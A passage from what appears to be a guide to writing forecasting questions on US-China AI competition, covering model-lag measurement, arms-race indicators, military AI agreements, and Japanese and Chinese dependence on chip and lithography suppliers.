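| A Chinese developer moves to Singapore in mid-2027 | It still counts as Chinese, because the headquarters on 1 January decides |
| A Chinese company retrains an American open-weight model and tops the index | It doesn't count if the company's own documents name the American model as the starting point |
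| Only people inside China can use a model | It counts if the index has a score for it |
| A company withdraws its model after a week | It still counts from its release date |
| A model comes out on 28 December, but its score only in February | It doesn't count, because the organisers save the data on 31 January |

The next step is a dry run on last year's data. In Epoch's table, an Alibaba model raised the best Chinese score to 145.26 in July 2025, and Qwen3-Max raised it to 145.28 in September. The first American model to beat both scores was o3, released on 16 April. The lags on the last day of each month from July to December were 106, 137, 167, 198, 228 and 259 days, an average of 183.

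That is just over the 180-day threshold, so the thresholds are at least not trivial. The result also depends heavily on the rules. Counting from o3's announcement would have added 117 days and moved the answer past 240. Measuring the lag on the day the best Chinese model came out would have given 100 days for the July model or 161 for Qwen3-Max, and which of them counts as best depends on a difference of 0.02 points. The 100-day figure is also shorter than the four-month minimum that Epoch reports. Epoch may count differently or have revised its scores since, which is a good reason for the question to state its own counting method.

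A dry run also shows how long the resolver will need. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the questions are important enough. Twelve monthly look-ups might take longer, so the organisers should prepare a spreadsheet of release dates and scores in advance.

Resolution criteria cannot cover every case, so the organisers can name a trusted arbiter or a resolution council to decide the rest according to the spirit of the question, though forecasters must then guess how the arbiter or council will rule. If somebody finds a serious flaw after the question opens, one option is to close the question early, score it under its original terms and open a corrected version.

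### Checks by language models

Much of this checking can be automated. The system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* began with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access turned them into 14,073 rough questions, and other agents added precise criteria to each. Four further agents then checked every question:

1. Does it reward research and good judgment?
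2. Are the criteria unambiguous?
3. Could another agent find the answer?
4. What is the probability of "yes"?

Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that received the top rating on the first three checks. They had planned to use the fourth check to remove questions with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but kept these because there were so few. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

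Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro then resolved the questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. To test the results, an expert resolved 100 of the questions by hand and found that three should have been annulled. In one case a government shutdown had stopped the data, and in the other two the named source didn't publish the information needed to resolve the question. The system had annulled only one of the three and had also given two wrong yes-or-no answers, making four errors in all.

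The paper estimates that 3.9% of the questions need annulment and that 4.9% of resolutions are wrong. The raw rates were 3% and 4%, but the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample, so 3 in 100 becomes 4 in 102. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The comparison is encouraging but weak, because the plausible range for the system's annulment rate is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes Metaculus's 8%. The system's questions also ran for less than three months, and Gil points out that longer questions have more time to become ambiguous.

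Human forecasters were harsher when they rated 149 of the questions. They accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

The agents had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, pages that load more data on a click, and long PDFs. They also struggled to establish that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. Gemini got it wrong because it took a lack of news about additions to mean there were none. On a question about whether a government web page had listed certain grants by a deadline, Gemini relied on the page's "last updated" date, while Opus 4.5 checked archived copies in some runs. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones will probably make fewer such mistakes.

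The four checks don't test whether a question bears on a larger claim. "Will a Chinese model lead the agentic coding ranking in March 2027?" could pass all of them and still be weak evidence of whether China is catching up. Ana and Ben have to judge that themselves, but they could give a model their finished criteria and ask it for twenty cases that would be hard to resolve before they look for a hostile reader.

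## Worked example: is AI driving an arms race?

Between the two world wars, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. In his model, a country spends more when its rival spends more or when it has motives of its own, and less when the expense becomes a burden:

yearly change in A's spending = k × B's spending − a × A's spending + g

yearly change in B's spending = l × A's spending − b × B's spending + h

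The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, a and b measure how much each country's own spending slows further increases, and g and h represent motives unrelated to the rival's weapons. If k × l is greater than a × b, the two budgets drive each other up without limit.

Suppose both countries spend 100, with reactions of 0.3, a drag of 0.2 and no other motives. Each adds 30 − 20 = 10 in the first year and 11 in the second, and spending keeps growing by 10% a year. Now suppose neither reacts to the other, but each has domestic motives worth 30 a year. Each again adds 30 − 20 = 10 in the first year, but growth then slows and spending levels off at 150. The first year's budgets are the same in both cases, so a test for an arms race needs several years of figures, or separate evidence that each country is reacting to the other.

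### Scharre's argument in 2021

Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more countries with roughly comparable capabilities must increase their military spending unusually fast at the same time. The increases must result from their rivalry, not domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10%.

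Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of more than $700 billion. Adding private investment would raise the figure, but most of that money doesn't go into weapons.

Wallace's test applies to whole military budgets, which makes it very hard for AI spending to pass. If the other $695 billion had grown by 4.5%, AI spending would have had to jump from $5 billion to about $44 billion in one year to lift the total by 10%. Applying the test to AI spending alone would make it too easy to pass. A rise from $5 billion to $6 billion would be 20% growth but would add only about 0.14% to the budget.

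Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous. He described it as a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe. Armies might automate more and more decisions to match a rival's speed, or deploy systems before testing them properly.

### Replies to Scharre

His argument relies on a figure that is six years old. Since then, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has ordered the Pentagon to build AI into various military systems. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Hegseth said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins".

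Defence budgets may also leave out the cost of developing military AI, because armies can buy commercial systems. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for keeping America ahead, reports that China's army does this, and that its purchases include DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter limits on Chinese access to chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the accounting problem would exist regardless.

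Others say the race is commercial. *AI and Arms Races*, from CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, argues that the leading companies want profit and are not building weapons, so revenue and market share are the most reliable measures. It also warns that there are so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

A third group means a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes the United States and China competing to automate AI research, and China stealing an American model. Anthropic dislikes calling this contest a "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

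### Five indicators

Each meaning of "arms race" calls for different evidence:

| Indicator | Meaning it tests | Latest value | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military budgets, and AI's share of them | Military build-up | AI took 0.7% of the US budget in fiscal 2020; China publishes no figure | Both budgets grow at ordinary rates and AI's share stays small |
| Official measures that name the rival | Action and reaction | A White House memorandum on Chinese copying of American models | New measures on AI give domestic reasons |
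| Safety rules dropped because of the rival | Race to the bottom on safety | Hegseth's statement that speed wins | Rules stay in place or tighten |
| Agreements and incident channels | All, but weakly | A dialogue, a safety channel and a disputed military rule, all in 2026 | Limits that both sides write down and keep |
| The American lead in months | Race to superintelligence | About two months expected for 1 January 2027 | A lead so wide that the follower stops competing |

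Only the spending row gives an amount, and that figure is the oldest. A researcher who wants a current one should repeat Bloomberg Government's count, using the same method for every year. CSET's two conflicting figures for the Pentagon's AI spending show how much the method matters.

NSTM-4, the White House science office memorandum in the second row, accuses foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models (train new models on their outputs), according to Fudan University. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington also tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen talks. Both are reactions to China. To find a race in Richardson's sense, a researcher would also have to look for Chinese reactions to American measures, and those reactions may not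 mention the United States.

Metaculus already has a question on the commercial meaning of "arms race". *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment* (will_aldred and elifland, 2023) asks forecasters to predict private AI investment in the two countries. But it is unclear which answer would support the claim, because a rising ratio could mean that America is racing harder or that China is dropping out. Someone testing for an arms race should therefore track the two amounts separately.

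### A question about spending

A question that asked only whether both budgets would grow by 10% would almost certainly resolve "no". Asking about the slower of the two keeps Wallace's requirement that both grow at once, and allows a lower line as well:

- **Title:** "How fast will the slower-growing of the American and Chinese military budgets grow in 2027?"
- **Criteria:** Take each country's growth from 2026 to 2027 after inflation. The answer is the lower of the two rates. Forecasters give the probability that it will be at least 5% and at least 10%.
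- **Source:** The first set of 2027 figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which makes its own estimate for China. Annul the question if SIPRI publishes no figure for either country by the end of 2028.
- **Closing date:** 31 January 2027.
- **Base rate:** If each country passed 10% in one year out of five, independently, both would pass it in one year out of 25, or 4%. Rivals often respond to the same events, so a forecaster might start a little higher. Wallace's normal rate of 4% to 5% suggests that the slower budget will usually miss the 5% line too.

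An answer below 5% would count against an arms race in Wallace's sense, though not against a commercial race or a race to build superintelligence. An answer above 10% would be evidence of a military build-up, but it wouldn't show that AI caused it, since ships and missiles could account for all the growth. The organisers should therefore publish AI's share of the American budget alongside the result.

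### A question about safety rules

Militaries sometimes skip tests even when no rival is pressing them. A V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed in April 2000, killing 19 people. Scharre reports that its developers had done only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic effect behind the crash, and that the programme manager blamed a funding deadline. Safety work can also stall for political reasons. In June 2026, infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

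A dropped rule therefore supports the arms-race claim only if somebody gives the rival as the reason. Politicians often do. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Senator Ted Cruz's argument in May 2025 that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation". Neither remark removed a rule, so the question needs a document:

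- **Title:** "Will the Pentagon relax a testing or human-control rule for AI in 2027 and give a foreign rival as a reason?"
- **Criteria:** "Yes" requires a public order, directive or waiver, dated in 2027, that removes or weakens a requirement to test an AI system or to have a person approve its actions. The same document, or an official statement released with it, must name China or competition with another country as a reason. General calls for speed don't count.
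- **Source:** The Pentagon's website and the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. A resolution council of three people decides whether a document weakens a requirement.
- **Closing date:** 31 January 2027. The question resolves on 31 March 2028.
- **Base rate:** Hegseth took office in January 2025, so there are two years to count.

The base rate for the two-year record depends heavily on the criteria. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If that counts as relaxing a rule, there is one case in two years. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as Bosse and colleagues did, gives (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 50%. Under the criteria above, Hegseth's statement doesn't count, because it accepts a risk in general without waiving any particular test. If nothing else qualifies, the starting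 estimate is (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 25%.

A "no" would be weak evidence against a race to the bottom, since the Pentagon can classify a waiver or leave out the reason for it. Outsiders are unlikely to see anything comparable in China, because they can't tell when a rule is dropped if it was never published. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year.

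### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation of AI the same day.

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence doesn't mention armed forces, and Xinhua presents it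 as Xi's proposal. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the rule on military decisions.

Suppose that a forecasting website had asked on 1 November, "Will the US and China agree on military AI by the end of 2026?" The answer would depend on which of three criteria the question writer had chosen:

| Criterion | Result after Shenzhen | Years from 2023 to 2026 that pass | Starting probability for a new year |
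|---|---|---|---|
| An official of either government announces a shared rule | Yes, on 20 November | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Both governments publicly acknowledge the same rule | No, unless Beijing confirms Bessent's account in time | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| The governments publish a joint document that contains the rule | No | 0 of 4 | 17% |

The last column uses the same arithmetic as the safety question, so two years out of four become (2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 50%. Four years is a very short record, but it shows that wording alone can triple the starting probability.

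Only 2024 passes the middle criterion. At a meeting in Peru that November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, after China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement, so 2024 fails the strict criterion.

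Both countries have also joined wider agreements on AI. South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together* reports that they were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. They also belong to the Asia-Pacific group APEC, whose members approved a pact on AI in 2025, according to Dawn (2025). Neither agreement contains a rule on military use. A question about "an AI agreement" would have resolved "yes" in each of the four years.

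The loose criterion gives too much weight to announcements. Bessent listed the rule among the main achievements of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to describe it generously. The strict criterion would miss an unwritten understanding that both armies followed. A Manifold market on official AI talks between the two governments used strict wording. It required a joint document with a specific safety test or framework, and excluded any vague agreement to "work toward safety".

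The middle criterion comes from Good Judgment's trade question *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025), under which an agreement counted only if both countries publicly acknowledged it. It is the best of the three for Shenzhen, but it needs some changes.

In May 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed this the week after the summit. A question that closed on the day of the summit would have missed the confirmation.

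The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that after that summit, the White House fact sheet mentioned rare earths and China's main account did not. The two governments can both acknowledge "an agreement" while describing different content.

Xi's words about human control in November don't show that he had accepted a new rule, so they don't confirm Bessent's account. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he had already called for AI to stay "under human control" at the White House on 24 September.

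At the September summit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Bessent accordingly spoke of decisions that "SI" makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). A resolver who insisted on the words "artificial intelligence" could miss the agreement.

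*Scope.* Bessent's rule covers "any military decisions", but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described it as covering major ones and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Under the broad version, a person would have to approve every shot from a ship's automatic missile defences, which work faster than people can. Neither navy is likely to have accepted that.

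With these repairs, a question for 2027 might read:

- **Title:** "Will the United States and China both commit publicly to the same rule on military AI in 2027?"
- **Criteria:** "Yes" requires each government to state in an official text, published in 2027, that both have accepted a particular limit on how armed forces use AI. The texts may be separate, and transcripts of government press briefings count. "AI", "SI", "superintelligence" and "autonomous weapons" all count as AI. A general promise of human control doesn't count, and neither does a repeat of the 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons.
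- **Source:** The websites of the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the Chinese foreign and defence ministries. A resolution council decides whether the two texts describe the same limit.
- **Closing date:** 31 January 2027. The question resolves on 31 January 2028, which leaves a month to find and translate texts from late December.
- **Base rate:** One year in four if the 2024 declaration counts as a precedent, which gives 33%. If only rules on other weapons count, there is none, which gives 17%.

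A "yes" would be evidence against the claim that competition prevents any restraint. It would be little evidence for or against a military build-up, because a government can keep people in charge of its weapons and still buy more of them. In Richardson's terms, an agreement weakens an arms race only if it makes each side react less to the other's spending. A rule about human control might do that by reducing fears of a surprise attack, but an agreed limit on the number of weapons would be much stronger evidence that the arms race was weakening.

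### The questions about AI 2027

Metaculus has turned the *AI 2027* scenario into a series of 16 questions. The announcement, *Forecast AI 2027*, came out on 12 June 2025. Three questions that bear on the race opened the day before, which suggests that they belong to the series:

| Question | Crowd forecast | Scheduled resolution |
|---|---|---|
| How many months ahead of the rest of the world will the US be on three AI benchmarks on 1 January 2027? | About 2 to 3 months | June 2027 |
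| Will the US government take control of any American AI company or project before 2029? | 20%, later 23% | December 2028 |
| Will the US government have a formal veto over the release of frontier AI before 2028? | 10% | December 2027 |

The first, Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), measures how close the race is. Forecasters expected a smaller lead than Epoch AI's average of seven months. Anthropic would read a small lead as a warning, because it thinks a close race pushes companies to release models without careful testing. It wants the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

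The other two questions, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025), are about how far Washington will take charge of AI. More government control would fit an arms race, but a government might also seize a company after an accident or demand a veto to protect consumers. A companion question could be whether the official order mentions China. Only 18 people contributed to the veto forecast.

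None of the three covers the most dramatic part of the scenario's race, the theft of an American model. A theft would be hard to score because the thief has every reason to keep quiet and the victim may not know. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* instead grades laboratories on five levels, according to which attackers they could robustly keep from stealing their models, but outsiders can't check those grades either. A resolvable question is whether, by a given date, the US government will publicly accuse China of stealing a frontier model's weights. It would measure accusations, which might rise with hostility as well as with theft.

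Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026* included the scenario's claim that China will nationalise its AI research, which traders put at 9% early in the year. A resolver would still have to decide whether directing private laboratories without owning them counts as nationalising research.

None of the three Metaculus questions is due to resolve before June 2027, although the scenario's writers have already graded some of its predictions. Two related questions from outside the series have resolved. One, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), concerned China's ability to compete at all. It resolved "yes" in May 2024, 19 months before its deadline, with the crowd at 83%, which would earn a Brier score of 0.03. This result satisfies Wallace's condition that rivals be roughly comparable, but not his condition on spending.

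The other asked whether the United States and China would join a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The part for 2025 resolved "no", and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gives 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035. In June 2026, a separate Metaculus question on an agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 stood at 9%. The 16% and 9% forecasts may be consistent, because the treaty question allows more time and would count an agreement that only monitors AI. But someone who quoted the 16% as "the chance of a US-China deal on AI" could make restraint look almost twice as likely as someone who quoted the 9%.

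## Worked example: is AI making states dependent on others?

A state depends on a supplier if it relies on them for something it needs and would have difficulty replacing them. The usual indicator, the share of imports that comes from one country, measures only the reliance. Suppose two countries each buy 90% of their AI chips from the same foreign supplier and have enough spares for six months, but one could switch suppliers in four months and the other would need two years. Their import shares are the same, but an embargo would do little harm to the first and leave the second short of chips for 18 months.

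In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye called the harm a country suffers before it can change its policies "sensitivity" and the harm that remains afterwards "vulnerability".

Replacing a supplier can become harder while the import share stays the same. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chipmakers can't keep up with demand and that the shortage gives the United States more leverage. The country that could switch in four months can do so only if another supplier has chips to sell.

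The 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how governments exploit such positions. Many global networks run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the article's examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

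The Dutch company ASML is a hub of this kind in chipmaking. It is the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, the US government pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of one to China in 2019. A question about dependence should therefore specify which government could stop the supply, since it may not be the government of the supplier's home country.

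### Where AI computing capacity is and who owns it

As of March 2025, about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China. All other countries shared the remaining 10%. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's capacity.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, classifies data centres by location, by the operator's home country and by the chip supplier's home country. An Amazon data centre in Osaka full of Nvidia chips is Japanese by location and American by the other two measures. All three measures describe reliance. To learn how hard replacement would be, we would also have to know how long it would take the Japanese customers to move elsewhere.

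### Foretell's semiconductor questions

Foretell, CSET's forecasting website, tried to measure China's dependence on foreign chip technology with a group of questions about American exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, China's total imports of both, and the revenue of the leading equipment makers.

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020), 63 people forecast how much of five companies' 2021 revenue would come from China. The companies were Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML. Forecasters divided their probability among five bands:

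| Share of revenue from China | Final crowd forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 20% | 4% | No |
| 20% to 25% | 14% | No |
| Over 25%, up to 30% | 44% | Yes |
| Over 30%, up to 35% | 29% | No |
| Over 35% | 8% | No |

With several bands, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for all of them:

0.04² + 0.14² + (1 − 0.44)² + 0.29² + 0.08² = 0.43

A person who knew nothing and gave each band 20% would have scored 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80. The crowd did much better than that. (This version runs from 0 to 2, and for a yes/no question it gives twice the score of the simpler formula.)

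The cluster's two questions on American chip exports had very different scores:

| Question | Forecasting closed | Crowd forecast for the band that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment makers' revenue from China, 2021 | 20 April 2021 | 44% | 0.43 |
| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | 1 March 2021 | 11% | 1.02 |
| US chip exports to China, 2022 | 1 January 2023 | 71% | 0.12 |

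In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2020), the crowd thought exports of $4.5 billion to $5.1 billion most likely. Exports came to more than $5.7 billion, and giving every range equal probability would have scored better than the crowd did. The excellent score comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021), where people could keep updating their forecasts until the year was over, so it is weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the figure in 2021.

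### What the revenue answer said about dependence

The revenue question measured how much the toolmakers relied on China, not how much China relied on them. Suppose Chinese factories buy $20 billion of equipment in each of two years, while the toolmakers' worldwide revenue grows from $70 billion to $80 billion. China's share falls from 29% to 25%, which moves the answer down a band even though Chinese factories bought the same amount.

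Even if the share had tracked Chinese purchases perfectly, high sales would have at least three possible explanations. Chinese factories may need the machines for current production, they may be stockpiling before the next export ban, or they may be building the capacity to stop importing chips. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, favours the third. It argues that the sales help China make advanced chips at home, and reports that 69% of the toolmakers' 2024 revenue from China came from state-owned firms. On that reading, more reliance on foreign equipment now leads to less reliance on foreign chips later. Foretell's trend departure could show that sales differed from the projection, but not which explanation was right.

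Stockpiling doesn't end dependence either, because the machines need maintenance. China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV, between 2021 and 2024. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* proposes restricting the servicing of machines already in China, which would have little point if the owners could easily do it themselves.

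Low sales are just as ambiguous. American chip exports to China exceeded $5.7 billion in the first half of 2021 and totaled between $8.5 billion and $10 billion in all of 2022, so the annual rate fell by at least 12%. Chinese buyers may have found better alternatives, which would suggest growing independence, or they may have lost access to American chips when Washington tightened its export controls in 2022.

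Totals can also hide dependence on the equipment that is hardest to replace. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, two other stages of chipmaking. In lithography, China makes about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Two analysts quoted in CSET's *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says* call lithography "the critical chokepoint". A question about equipment in general could show reliance falling while China remained just as exposed to a ban on lithography machines.

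### RAND's questions about lithography

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, asked directly about replacement. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow there, wanted to know whether American export controls would push China into making its own lithography machines. In an interview with the RAND Forecasting Initiative, she presented two questions:

- Will a Chinese organisation produce immersion DUV machines that can process at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026?
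- Will a Chinese organisation produce or sell EUV machines that can process at least 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030?

A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips at once, and an immersion machine focuses light more sharply through a layer of water. The speed requirement excludes machines that work in a laboratory but are too slow for a factory. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), 140 wafers an hour is roughly half the speed of ASML's latest DUV model, and prototypes and demonstration machines don't count. When forecasting closed at the end of November 2024, the crowd gave "yes" a 37% chance.

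The criteria don't cover where the parts come from. AI Futures Project reports that China's EUV prototype uses components salvaged from older ASML machines and others bought second-hand from ASML's suppliers. Chinese firms also make less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals that the country's DUV machines need. A fast Chinese machine with German lenses and Japanese chemicals would have resolved the question "yes" even though China would still have depended on Germany and Japan.

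Dang planned to compare the crowd with RAND's own analysts, and the resulting report came out in May 2026. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* assesses crowdsourcing alongside the Delphi method, in which experts on a panel give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026) reports that the crowd and the Delphi panel named similar factors, and that the panel, which had emphasised how little time China had, was slightly more accurate.

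This is thin evidence that panels beat crowds. Only the 2026 deadline had passed by the time the report appeared, so the forecasts could be checked against only one yes/no outcome. The answer was probably "no", since the best Chinese immersion machine that AI Futures Project could identify in 2025 was a reported prototype. When the answer is "no", the lower forecast scores better, so even if 37% had been exactly right, a panel that said 25% would have scored better 63% of the time. The crowd also had less reason to be careful, because the platform told people in advance that it would not score these questions.

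The deadline matters too. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports what looks like the event in the question, but the headline covers all DUV machines, including older types without immersion, and gives no speed. If a qualifying machine arrived a few months into 2026, the panel would keep its better score, but the machine would matter more than the score to someone who wanted to know whether export controls were working.

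### How long would it take to replace ASML?

Other forecasts about Chinese lithography seem to disagree wildly, partly because of wording:

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's crowd, November 2024 | A Chinese immersion DUV machine that processes 140 wafers an hour, before 2026 | 37% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | A Chinese-made immersion DUV machine in volume production anywhere, before 2028 | 70% |
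| AI Futures Project | Chinese immersion DUV machines making 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale | 2032 to 2038 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | China manufactures EUV equipment | Median of November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese EUV machines making 5-nanometre chips at commercial scale | 2037 to 2044 |

The Metaculus forecasts come from two 2023 questions, *Will a Chinese-made ArFi lithography machine be used in volume production* (23 forecasters) and *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically* (27 forecasters). "Manufacture" in the second question could cover a handful of slow machines. AI Futures Project notes that ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so two reasonable readings of the word can give dates 13 years apart.

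AI Futures Project uses base rates from ASML's history to estimate how many years replacement would take. The industry had its first experimental DUV machine in 1988 and made 7-nanometre chips commercially in 2018, 30 years later. China's leading lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was founded in 2002, so the same interval gives 2032. Another method compares the machines themselves. The best Chinese prototype of 2025 resembles ASML's work in 2007, and ASML needed another 8 to 11 years to reach 7-nanometre chips, which points to 2033 to 2036.

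One company is a tiny sample, and the project gives reasons to adjust in both directions. China knows which of ASML's experiments failed, has hired former ASML staff, and can draw on a $48 billion state fund. But Chinese chipmakers avoid inferior domestic machines when they can get ASML's, and SMEE sells almost none of its 90-nanometre model. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that a 2015 government roadmap set targets of making half of the country's 90-nanometre lithography machines at home before 2020 and producing immersion machines before 2025. SMEE's low sales suggest that China missed the 90-nanometre target, which is a reason for caution in using official targets as forecasts.

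Even if the gap is half as long as ASML's history suggests, it would still last several years, a long time to go without the best chips. Its length is a better measure of China's dependence than the toolmakers' revenue.

### Three questions for Japan

Most states worried about dependence are neither the United States nor China. Japan is a useful case because other countries depend on it for chipmaking equipment and chemicals, while it buys much of its AI technology from American companies. The three questions below cover chips, cloud services and models.

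*Chips.* Customs figures would be the obvious source, but they record where a chip was made. An Nvidia processor made in Taiwan counts as Taiwanese, although Washington decides who may buy it. The designer's nationality is a better guide:

- **Title:** "What share of Japan's supercomputing power will come from American-designed chips in November 2027?"
- **Criteria:** Add up the measured performance of every computer in Japan on the November 2027 TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. The answer is the share from machines whose main processors an American company designed. The headquarters of the designer's parent company on 1 January 2027 decides its nationality. Forecasters give the probability that the share will be at least 60%, 75% and 90%.
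- **Source:** The TOP500 website. If there is no November list, use the one from June 2027.
- **Closing date:** 31 January 2027.

The answer won't be 100% as long as Fugaku is on the list, because the Japanese company Fujitsu designed its processors. The question writer should check on the latest list that the current share lies between the outer lines. The list leaves out many commercial AI clusters because their owners don't submit results. Fugaku also counts as Japanese even though a Taiwanese factory made its chips, so the question measures dependence on American designers only.

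Japan's Digital Agency runs Government Cloud, a programme through which ministries and towns rent computing from approved companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle qualified. In 2023 the agency also accepted a Japanese company, Sakura Internet, on condition that it met the remaining requirements by March 2026.

- **Title:** "What share of the systems on Japan's Government Cloud will run on a Japanese company's service at the end of 2027?"
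- **Criteria:** A system belongs to the company whose data centres hold its main database. A Japanese firm that resells Amazon's service counts as Amazon. Forecasters give the probability that the share will be at least 1%, 5% and 20%.
- **Source:** Figures from the Digital Agency. The organisers should ask before the question opens whether the agency will release a count by company, and choose another question if it won't.
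- **Closing date:** 31 January 2027.

This comes closer to measuring how hard replacement would be, because a public body must have found a Japanese service good enough for every system that runs on one. The organisers should also ask how many of those systems moved from an American company, since switching is much harder than starting on a Japanese service.

*Models.* If American companies withdrew their models, Japan could still run any model whose weights it had downloaded. The question is how much worse that model would be:

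- **Title:** "On average, how many days will the best model Japan could keep running trail American models in 2027?"
- **Criteria:** On the last day of each month, take the highest-scoring model that has downloadable weights, comes from a developer outside the United States and has a licence that allows use in Japan. Measure and average its lag as in the question about China catching up. Forecasters give the probability that it will be at most 60, 120 and 180 days.
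- **Source:** The same index, saved copy and fall-backs as in that question.
- **Closing date:** 30 January 2027.

By Raschka's figures, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed closed models by 93 days on 3 December 2026, which could serve as a starting point. An average gap of 60 days or less would be evidence against the claim that Japan depends heavily on American models, however many it uses.

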